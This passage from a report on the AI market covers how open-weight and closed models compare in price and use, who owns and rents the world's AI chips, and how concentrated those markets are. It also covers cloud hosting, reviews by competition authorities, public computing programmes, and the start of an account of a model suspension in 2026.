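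Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They too found that open-weight models were much cheaper than closed models of similar ability but accounted for a minority of use. They also estimated that the short-run price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%, was slightly above one. If a model's price falls by 10%, its customers buy a little over 10% more tokens, so they spend about as much as before. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) still uses these estimates, although the market has changed a great deal since.

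### Why buyers pay more

Closed models can be worth the extra money even when their scores are only slightly higher. Suppose an agent completes a programming task 90% of the time with a closed model that costs $8 per task, and 80% of the time with an open-weight model that costs $1. If each failure takes up $100 of an engineer's time, the closed model costs $8 + 0.1 × $100 = $18 per task on average, and the open-weight model costs $1 + 0.2 × $100 = $21. If a failure costs only $50, the averages are $13 and $11. The closed model is cheaper overall when a failure costs more than $70.

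The same customer may therefore sensibly buy Claude for programming and DeepSeek for sorting emails. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, Gillin (2026) quotes Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything builds apps with AI, who compares using frontier models for everything to "chartering a jet to cross the street." Tunguz finds in *Model release exhaustion* that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art. The six models that handle most of those tokens deliver about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of Claude Fable 5's price.

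Begeek reports that Jesse Zhang, who runs the AI company Decagon, thinks businesses try out a new idea on the best closed model and move it to a cheaper open-weight model once it works. If he is right, closed developers keep their revenue only as long as customers keep finding new uses. That would fit the gateway data, in which spending on closed models grew while their share of tokens shrank.

Outside the routing platforms, customers also pay for convenience. Closed services often come with the security certifications and data-protection terms that a bank or hospital requires. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. These shares imply that every respondent used at least one kind, so the survey doesn't cover developers who use neither. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often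 than closed ones. Respondents named infrastructure costs (27%), security or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) as challenges more often than poor performance (17%).

Mozilla blames the production gap on inadequate tools rather than on models or budgets. The survey partly supports this, since developers who gave up on open models mostly cited operational problems. But hiring people to solve those problems also costs money. Large organisations can afford to build the missing tools, so they can operate models independently more easily than small ones can.

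### The 88% figure for enterprises

According to the World Economic Forum's article on open weights, three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' production API use, which seems hard to reconcile with an open-weight majority on Vercel's gateway. The figure almost certainly comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The newsletter kcalhoon gives Menlo's estimates of enterprise spending as 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, which add up to 88%.

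Menlo's percentages are shares of spending, and closed models' share of spending is larger than their share of use because they cost more. On Vercel's gateway in July, the four largest closed developers received 89% of spending, close to Menlo's 88% for three developers, while open-weight models handled 36% of tokens. Treating Menlo's 88% as a share of use would therefore overstate how much of companies' AI work runs on closed models.

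The sources also have opposing interests. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which its figures rank first. Reflection, whose employee wrote the World Economic Forum article, develops open-weight models and benefits if readers think the closed market is too concentrated. Neither interest makes the number wrong, and Menlo's market-share figures give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,770, well into the highly concentrated range. But the estimate predates the rapid growth of open-weight models in 2026.

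The American telephone company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so each dollar it saves per million tokens is worth about $16 million a year. It fine-tunes the models on its own data and finds them at least as good as closed ones for the tasks it gives them. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, built an internal chat service on open-weight models and never sends customer data to outside closed models. These companies may not be typical, because they are large and technical, and journalists looked for firms that had switched.

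### What people do with downloaded weights

Usage data from routing platforms covers hosted models, but researchers can also download a model's weights and use them in ways that a closed service doesn't allow. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied such uses in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and looked at up to 100 of the most cited papers that mentioned each family in the title or abstract. Of more than 500 papers from 2019 to 2024, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. They compared those 258 papers with 137 that used closed models.

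They sorted what the researchers did into eight kinds of use. Five were possible only with the weights:

- continued pretraining, which gives a finished model more general knowledge;
- compression, which makes it smaller or faster;
- combination with other models, for example to link text with images;
- hardware benchmarking, which measures how well a model runs on particular chips;
- other modifications to the model.

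Fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings mostly needed the weights too. Some closed services offer limited versions of both, but researchers can't choose their own training method or look closely inside the model. The eighth use was prompting, or sending a model text and studying its answers, and researchers with closed models did almost nothing else.

This is good evidence that published weights make more kinds of research possible. But Miller and colleagues selected papers that needed weights, so their sample can't show what share of all research depends on them. It also leaves out companies that modify models without publishing anything. Academics took part in nearly 90% of the papers and companies in about half. American organisations contributed to 64% and Chinese ones to 38%. These shares may be skewed, because academics publish more than companies do and most of the papers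 are in English.

Most of the models in these papers had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and could run on one GPU or a small cluster. K3 has at least 40 times as many parameters. The researchers could examine and alter the models without anyone's consent, but those models were well below the frontier. A laboratory that wants to study how the most capable systems work needs either much more hardware or a developer willing to give it access to a model's internals.

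Download counts cover more people but show less about how they use the models. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, compiled weekly Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They found that Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their earlier share to independent developers, community groups and, by 2025, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. They also describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress or adapt other people's models, so a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen may come from a volunteer with no connection to the company.

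Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. An automated test that fetches a model every time a programmer changes some code can produce hundreds of downloads a day, with nobody reading the output, while a host can download K3 once and serve it to a million people. The counts also favour small models over frontier models, because more machines can run them. Miller and colleagues similarly chose not to rely on download figures as a measure of impact, because the figures are hard to connect with actual research. The counts do show which developers' models people choose to build on, which matters to anyone worried about reliance on Chinese developers.

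### Use by country

Most people who use AI do so through a service run by someone else. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that about 16% of the world's population used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Its country estimates are based on data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. In the richer countries of the "Global North", 24.7% of working-age people used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the rest of the world. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had the highest shares, at more than 60%, while the United States was at 28%.

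Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population in the places Anthropic serves. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of the population, and India's was about a quarter of its share. Countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country with twice another's income per person would use Claude about 60% more per person.

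Cloud services can reach anyone with an internet connection, so a country's residents can use frontier models widely without having the weights or the chips. Singapore and the Emirates lead without relying on people running models at home, which is the strongest evidence that hosted access can spread use. But income still limits who benefits, and developers and governments can exclude whole countries, as Anthropic does by not offering Claude in China.

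Microsoft found that DeepSeek was especially popular in China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba, where American services are restricted or absent. It estimated that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as elsewhere, and pointed to its free chatbot and open licence as reasons. The chatbot probably matters more for ordinary users. Someone in Nairobi who uses the free app can use the model but does not control it, although other companies, including African ones with enough hardware, could offer the same model if DeepSeek withdrew it.

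Routing data is less useful for comparing countries. Shah reports that the United States, Singapore, Germany and China had the largest shares of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, in that order. Singapore has about six million people, so its second place probably reflects where companies register or pay their bills. In Mozilla's survey, between 25% and 29% of developers complained about infrastructure costs in every region with a large enough sample, rich or poor, from Western Europe to South Asia. But the survey covered only people already building with AI, so it would have missed those whom the cost had put off altogether.

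### Do open releases make closed models cheaper?

The open letter's signatories expect open weights to lower prices across the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) combined OpenRouter's prices for 318 models with other records from 2020 to 2026 and found that tokens had become about 600 times cheaper. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Better chips and algorithms would have lowered prices to some extent even if every developer had kept its weights closed.

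Du used a Chow test to look for a break in the price trend. The test fits one trend to the data before a chosen date and another after it, then checks whether the two fit significantly better than a single trend. Du found a break in May 2024 and interprets it as a shift from price falls driven by technology to falls driven by competition. Market concentration also declined. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, though it remained in the highly concentrated range.

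The test can show when a change happened, but not why. In May 2024, DeepSeek released its V2 model with open weights at a very low price, and Chinese competitors soon cut their prices. In the same month, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a closed model, at half the price of its predecessor. Either release could have caused the break. If Du picked the month by searching the data for the largest change, the reported significance (*p* = 0.005) is overstated, because searching many dates will often turn up an apparent break by chance.

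In July 2026, the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% because customers moved to cheaper models, including closed ones such as GPT-5-Nano. If they had kept June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about the same. Anthropic's tokens cost an average of 4.4 times as much as everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June, partly because the expensive Fable 5 returned to the gateway.

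Closed developers have responded mainly by adding cheaper models. Anthropic's Opus 5 costs about half as much per token as Fable 5. Nine in ten teams that used Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model, TechCentral.ie reports. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper versions of their flagship models, which Infostart describes as a sign of a sharper price war with Chinese competitors. Price pressure appears much weaker at the top of the market. GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet within two days of being added to the gateway it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models.

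Prices of open-weight models can rise too. DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August 2026, charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for output, depending on the model. Because the weights are public, another host can undercut DeepSeek if it has spare chips and can serve the model cheaply enough. Customers of a closed model have no such alternative when its developer raises the price.

The evidence so far fits the view that customers save money by switching to open-weight models, and that these models perhaps push closed developers to offer cheaper ones. It doesn't establish how much open releases have lowered the price of closed models. To find out, economists would need to compare closed models that suddenly faced a capable open-weight rival with similar closed models that did not. Suppose prices fell by 40% over the following three months in the first group and by 25% in the second. The release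 would then account for 15 percentage points of the first group's fall, provided prices in both groups would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage.

That condition is hard to meet. Developers may cut prices before a release they expect, and a company that lowers the price of its programming model may lower its other prices too, which would spoil the comparison group. Researchers would also have to compare models of equal ability, since a developer can sell a better model at the same list price. They would need the prices large customers actually pay, which are mostly in private contracts.

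Even then, they would have measured the effect of a cheap competitor, and a closed model could have had the same effect. The way Chinese developers release models offers a partial solution. Moonshot sold access to K3 before it published the weights, so any price cut by competitors in between would be a response to the service, and a further cut after the weights came out might be a response to openness. A single case would prove little, because competitors knew the weights were coming and rarely change their list prices within two weeks. Several dozen such releases, including some where the developer unexpectedly withheld the weights, could begin to separate the two effects.

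## Who owns the data centres and hosts the models

Competing hosts can keep the price of an open-weight model down only if they have chips to run it on. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Four of them rent chips to others, and some also develop closed models or hold shares in companies that do.

### The largest owners

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip of its own design, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

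By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of roughly 20 million H100s. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together own over 70% of this computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) uses the same data to give each company's approximate holdings. The shares below are those holdings divided by 20 million.

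| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share | Rents chips to others | Develops large models itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | yes | yes, at the frontier |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | yes | yes, less advanced |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | yes | yes, less advanced |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | no | yes |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | yes, its main use for them | no |
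| All Chinese companies | just over 1 million | 5% | some do | some do |
| Everyone else | under 5 million | about 24% | some do | some do |

Epoch AI finds that the five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The rise may be slowing. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia told investors its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and that other customers had contributed most of the growth.

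Epoch AI builds these estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports. The estimates measure arithmetic speed, but memory often matters more for inference. Epoch warns that its conversions work best for training, and TPUs make up four-fifths of Google's capacity, so Google's lead in inference could be larger or smaller than the table suggests. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate puts smuggling at over 100,000 chips in 2024, which would add about half a percentage point.

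The largest owners are buying far more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists their planned capital spending for 2026 as of October:

- Amazon, $220 billion;
- Google, $195 to $205 billion;
- Microsoft, $170 billion;
- Meta, $135 to $145 billion.

Together they plan to spend $720 to $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies. The fifth is probably SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and plans to spend $88.1 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses.

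Google, Meta and Amazon no longer earn enough to cover their capital spending. In the third quarter of 2025, the three together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, while Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left. Alphabet, Google's parent, has announced plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta has announced plans to sell $95 billion. SpaceX has joined the largest owners as a newcomer, but few others could raise $88 billion in a year.

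### Owning chips, renting them out and using them

The companies with the best closed models mostly don't own the chips those models run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers had in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval | Who owns most of the chips |
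|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in all. Their share of the world's capacity depends on how many of the 20 million sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests about 16 million if installation takes three months, which puts the share at 38%, and about 12 million if it takes six, which puts it at 51%. Epoch thinks the share was probably under half.

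No one has published a full breakdown of how the rest of the AI capacity is used. Google and Meta run large models to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and many smaller developers train their own models. Epoch also lists running open-weight models as a likely use. At the end of 2025, a great deal of AI capacity was outside the leading laboratories, although much of it was already in use for other work.

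Owners also rent to their competitors. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its own Grok models. It holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. If the full amount were for Colossus 1 alone, the rate would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, so the true rate is somewhat lower. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, and Meta rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents chips from smaller clouds and rents them out again to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

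These deals make it less likely that owners will keep their chips from everyone else, but they also show that scarce capacity goes to the developers that can pay the most. The hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. A small company that hosts open-weight models has to rent in the same market as a developer that can pay $15 billion a year.

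OpenAI and Anthropic may come to use most of the world's AI chips. In an illustration from Epoch, their joint share starts at 20% and their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share therefore grows by a third annually, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. The illustration extrapolates recent growth rates, and Epoch doubts that spending can rise fast enough to sustain them. But if something like this happens, hosts of open-weight models will have to compete for a much smaller share of the chips, even if the number of chip owners stays the same.

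### How concentrated is ownership?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the owners starts with the squares of the five largest shares:

25² + 17² + 12.5² + 11² + 5² ≈ 1,220.

The other 29.5% belongs to owners whose individual shares are mostly unknown. They add almost nothing to the index if each holds very little, and at most about 150 points if none holds more than Oracle's 5%. The index therefore lies between roughly 1,220 and 1,370, a range in which the US Department of Justice would call a market moderately concentrated.

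A company looking to rent chips has fewer suppliers to choose from, because Meta has no cloud business and a Western host may be unable or unwilling to use a Chinese one. Without Meta and the Chinese companies, the index rises to between 1,550 and 1,720, below the department's threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. But Google says only about half of its AI capacity goes to its cloud division. Counting only that half lowers the index to between 1,230 and 1,460.

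Revenue gives a similar result. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates by the research firm Synergy that Amazon had 26% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, while no other company had more than 4%. Those shares and the smaller ones Synergy lists give an index of about 1,360. AI services make up only around a third of this market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so the close agreement may be partly coincidence.

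Chip supply is much more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide more than half of the world's AI computing power and Google's about a fifth, so the index by chip designer is at least 50² + 20² = 2,900. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google has begun to sell TPUs to other data-centre operators and has agreed to supply them through Oracle and a company called Crux AI. This may give hosts an alternative to Nvidia, but they would be buying it from a company that sells a closed frontier model.

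Menlo Ventures' estimates for American enterprises give a concentration index of at least 2,770 for spending on models, about twice the figure for chip ownership. If open weights shift control from the sellers of closed models to the owners of chips, they shift it to a less concentrated group. The two markets aren't strictly comparable, and Google is large in both.

The index also treats every owner as independent, although Amazon and Google both hold shares in Anthropic. Counting the two as one owner would add 2 × 25 × 12.5 = 625 points and raise the total above 1,800. That would overstate their ties, since they compete hard for cloud customers, but it shows how much the result depends on how shared investments are counted.

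### Where the machines are

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and customers choose which region runs their work. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 paper by the Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, sorts countries into three groups according to which AI chips the largest cloud companies offer in regions located there. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training advanced models, the "Compute South" has older or weaker chips better suited to inference, and the "Compute Desert" has no public-cloud AI chips. Most countries are in the Compute Desert. The researchers later surveyed nine providers and found AI-capable regions in only a little over 30 countries.

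The later paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguishes three sources of control over a data centre: the country where it stands, the nationality of the company that runs it, and the nationality of the company that designed its chips. If Amazon owns a data centre in Germany that runs on Nvidia chips, German courts can order a search of the building, while the United States can put legal pressure on Amazon's headquarters and use export controls to limit which chips reach Germany.

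Just over 30 countries host AI regions, but American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of those regions, and American-designed chips dominate outside China. A country that persuades Microsoft to build locally gains jobs, tax revenue and jurisdiction over the site, but it still depends on an American operator and American chips.

Counting regions is a limited measure because a region with a few hundred AI chips counts as much as one with half a million. The survey also covers only clouds that anyone can rent from, which leaves out sites such as Colossus. Market share gives a rough check on scale, and the United States accounts for 44% of the world cloud market, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). Training is more concentrated still. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated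 training compute of notable models by the developer's country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. These totals don't show where the chips are, because an American company can train a model in Norway.

A hospital in a country without an AI region can still use an open-weight model by renting chips abroad, and for most purposes the slight delay won't matter. The hospital may, however, object to patient records leaving the country or to a foreign government being able to interfere with the service. If it can afford and import a server, it can avoid both problems by running the model itself, which a closed model wouldn't allow.

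### Who hosts open-weight models

The largest cloud providers sell open-weight models alongside closed ones. Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry let customers pick a model from a catalogue and pay by the token, and both have carried DeepSeek's and Meta's models. A business that already keeps its data with Amazon can use DeepSeek without signing a new contract or sending data to China.

Specialist inference companies are the main alternative. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten compete on price, speed and how soon they offer new models. They rent much of their capacity, often from several cloud providers, so a customer who leaves Amazon for Fireworks may still be using Amazon's machines. Others, such as Cerebras, run models on chips they designed themselves.

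The "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, sit between these hosts and the hyperscalers. TelecomTV names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fastest-growing clouds of 2026. They are still small. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has 2% of the cloud market. According to Haranas, Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. Nvidia has invested in several of them, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Together AI, so renting from them reduces a host's dependence on Amazon and Microsoft more than its dependence on Nvidia.

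Companies can also run models in their own data centres, but these hold a shrinking share of capacity. According to Synergy figures reported by Network World, their share of all data-centre capacity fell from 56% in 2018 to 32% now. Synergy expects it to fall to 19% by 2031, while hyperscalers' share rises from 48% to 67%. These figures cover all computing, not just AI. Synergy adds that demand for AI has boosted companies' own data centres after years without growth, so the number of private machines able to run an open-weight model is probably rising even as their share of capacity falls.

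### Do open weights only move control to the landlords?

Suppose ten hosts sell the same open-weight model and all rent from the same three clouds. Competition among the hosts limits their markups but not the rent they pay. If renting chips makes up 70% of a host's costs and rents rise by 30%, as GPU prices did in early 2026, every host's costs rise by 21%. No host can avoid the increase and undercut the others, so customers end up paying most of it. To this extent, critics such as Amodei are right that the owners of the machines gain from open weights.

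The seller of a closed model pays the same rent and then sets its own margin. Say it costs $1 to produce a million tokens of either model. Ten competing hosts might charge $1.20, while the only seller of a closed model can charge $5 if customers value it enough. After the rise in rents, the hosts might charge $1.45. Their customers still pay less than a third of the closed price, and the landlords have taken 21 cents of it, far less than the sole seller's margin. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the prices on Vercel's gateway, where open-weight tokens cost about an eighth as much as closed ones. (Part of that difference reflects quality and model size, so one can't put all of it down to competition.)

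A cloud company also has less power over the model itself than the developer of a closed model does. It rents out machines that can run anything, and it usually doesn't train the model or decide how it answers. If a company hosting an open model has a dispute with its cloud provider, it can copy the model files to another provider and offer its customers the same model. Someone who loses access to a closed model has to switch to a different one, rewrite prompts and test everything again.

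A host can switch cloud providers only if another one has spare capacity. Serving a model like Kimi K3 efficiently takes dozens of closely connected chips, and in a tight market large customers reserve these months or years ahead. A host with a long contract is fairly safe from price increases but can't easily leave, while one that rents by the hour can leave but may not find capacity elsewhere. Unreserved capacity therefore protects hosts more than having many cloud providers does, but there is no public data on how much of it exists.

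An owner can also favour its own products. Google could give its scarce TPUs to Gemini before it rents any to a company that hosts DeepSeek. The incentives are less clear for a cloud company with no leading model of its own. When Amazon sells Claude, Anthropic pays for the chips and also gives Amazon a share of the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. When Amazon sells an open-weight model, it can keep nearly all of the price but competes with every other host. Amazon may well earn more from Claude, and it also gains if its shares in Anthropic rise in value.

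### Stakes and revenue shares

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reached about $13 billion, according to Grogan. By February 2026, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $60.6 billion. Google also owns shares in Anthropic. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

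Grogan regards these deals as a loop. A cloud company invests in a developer, which spends the money on that company's chips. The cloud company records the spending as revenue, and the developer's growing need for chips justifies a higher valuation in the next round. An ordinary investor would press the developer to spend less on computing, whereas a cloud company profits when the developer spends more. Grogan also attributes escalating training costs largely to this arrangement, which is much harder to believe. DeepSeek, which has no such investor, showed that developers can economise, but OpenAI and Anthropic also have outside investors and paying customers, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

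Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud as its own revenue, and it pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models, and Microsoft paid for the chips. OpenAI may not have had operational control of those chips, in which case it could not have moved them from serving customers to research. A developer can therefore keep its weights secret while another company controls the hardware that serves many of its users.

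OpenAI and Anthropic each depend less on a single cloud than they did in 2024. OpenAI now rents from Google and Amazon as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceX to its suppliers. As a result, hosts of open-weight models now bid against the two biggest customers for AI chips in nearly every cloud they might rent from.

### What competition authorities found

Most of these contracts are confidential, so the best evidence comes from authorities that can demand documents. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over details of their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes and, in some cases, a share of the developers' revenue. They had also gained various rights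 to be consulted, to exercise some control or to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud.

The staff saw three ways the partnerships could harm competition: by leaving other developers short of chips and engineers, by making it costly for OpenAI or Anthropic to change clouds, and by giving the cloud companies technical and business information that their competitors lack. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and some of the restrictions it describes have since loosened.

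In July 2025, an independent group at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued its final decision on the cloud market as a whole. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received between 30% and 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. Those two shares alone give a concentration index between 1,800 and 3,200, well above the worldwide figure. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. The group blamed charges for moving data out of a cloud, technical differences between clouds, and Microsoft's terms for running its software on competitors' machines. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose rules of conduct on them.

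Open weights solve part of this problem, since a customer who changes clouds can have the new host download the model from a public repository. The customer's records, its security settings and the software around the model are harder to move. A bank with ten years of data at Amazon will probably rent its open-weight model there too, even if another host charges less.

The European Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing in November 2025. Two examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, although neither meets the Act's usual size thresholds. The Commission aimed to finish these within about a year. The third examines whether the Act, which lawmakers wrote mainly with consumer platforms in mind, can deal with cloud computing. Gatekeeper rules could strengthen model hosts and their customers by making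 it easier to switch clouds, but they wouldn't increase the supply of chips.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face. The deal would combine the largest supplier of AI chips with the main distributor of open-weight models. It would also give Nvidia the core team behind llama.cpp, whom Hugging Face hired in February.

Figures from Lee and colleagues show what Nvidia might gain. By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware. Its developers had accepted about 800 changes to its support for CUDA, Nvidia's own software, almost twice as many as for Apple's chips. They had accepted about 280 for Intel's chips and about 130 for Huawei's. Versions for Nvidia made up 24.3% of downloads, followed by Apple (8.7%), Huawei (6.3%), AMD (5.5%) and Intel (4.5%). Nvidia's lead is smaller here than in data centres, and local inference is one of the few areas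 where several other chip makers have a substantial following.

If the purchase closes, Nvidia could slow work on support for competitors' chips or make its own chips the default, without removing any models from the site. It would have little reason to restrict downloads, since every organisation that runs its own model is a potential customer for its hardware. Users could also copy popular weights elsewhere and maintain their own version of llama.cpp. The danger for them is that models gradually become less convenient to run on other companies' chips. Lee and colleagues suggest that governments fund the maintenance of such software and examine how far it depends on particular companies and file formats. This would make sense whoever owns Hugging Face.

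### Public computing programmes

Konwinski and others want governments to provide the chips that small organisations can't afford. Several governments have started to do this, on very different terms.

The United States launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers time on government supercomputers, along with cloud credits and models that companies donate. By late 2025 it had supported more than 600 projects. Applicants must describe their research and win an allocation, so the pilot suits a university team with a defined project much better than a hospital that needs a model running every day.

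The European Union had chosen 19 "AI Factories" by October 2025. These centres offer supercomputers and technical help, mainly to researchers and small companies. The largest machine linked to the programme, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

India instead pays part of the cost of renting chips from private data centres. The government says it has made more than 38,000 chips available at an average of 65 rupees per chip per hour, or about 75 US cents at 2025 exchange rates. At that price, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $35,000 a month, compared with $380,000 at the Hugging Face rate. One Indian developer, Sarvam, received 4,096 H100s to train a model for Indian languages.

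Switzerland trained a public model, Apertus, from scratch on its national supercomputer, Alps. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released its weights, code, training recipe and data documentation in September 2025.

The next table compares three of these programmes with OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, counting every chip as one H100. The last column shows how many 64-chip clusters each could fill.

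| Programme or machine | Chips | Share of OpenAI's capacity | Clusters of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's subsidised chips | 38,000 | 2.2% | about 590 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 24,000 | 1.4% | 375 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | over 10,000 | 0.6% | about 165 |

None of these programmes comes close to a leading laboratory's computing capacity, and OpenAI's had been growing fourfold each year. But running an existing model takes far less capacity. At the highest speed that vLLM reports for K3, 2,000 tokens per chip per second, one chip could produce about 170 million tokens a day, so about 260 chips could handle the 45 billion tokens that AT&T processes daily. Even at a tenth of that speed, 2,600 chips would be enough, which is about a ninth of JUPITER. The real number would be higher, because scientific supercomputers usually lack the very fast links between 64 chips that Moonshot recommends, and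 scientists already use these machines for other work. Even so, a government would need only a small fraction of a frontier laboratory's capacity to guarantee its universities and hospitals the use of a good open-weight model.

Apertus shows that chips are not the only obstacle to training a competitive model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out a few months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, yet K2.5 is a far stronger model. Moonshot used a more efficient mixture-of-experts design and trained its model extensively for reasoning and agent work, and it may have learned from closed models. The Swiss team behind Apertus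 used only data it could document and excluded websites whose owners had asked to be left out.

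## Cases in which access was withdrawn, withheld or replaced

In the best-documented disputes of 2025 and 2026, governments and model developers made the decisions about access, although a cloud company could also switch off any model that runs on its machines. How widely a decision affected access depended on whether it bound the one company that held the weights, the customers, or the many hosts of a published model.

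### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, but three days later nobody could use either model. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could buy access. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

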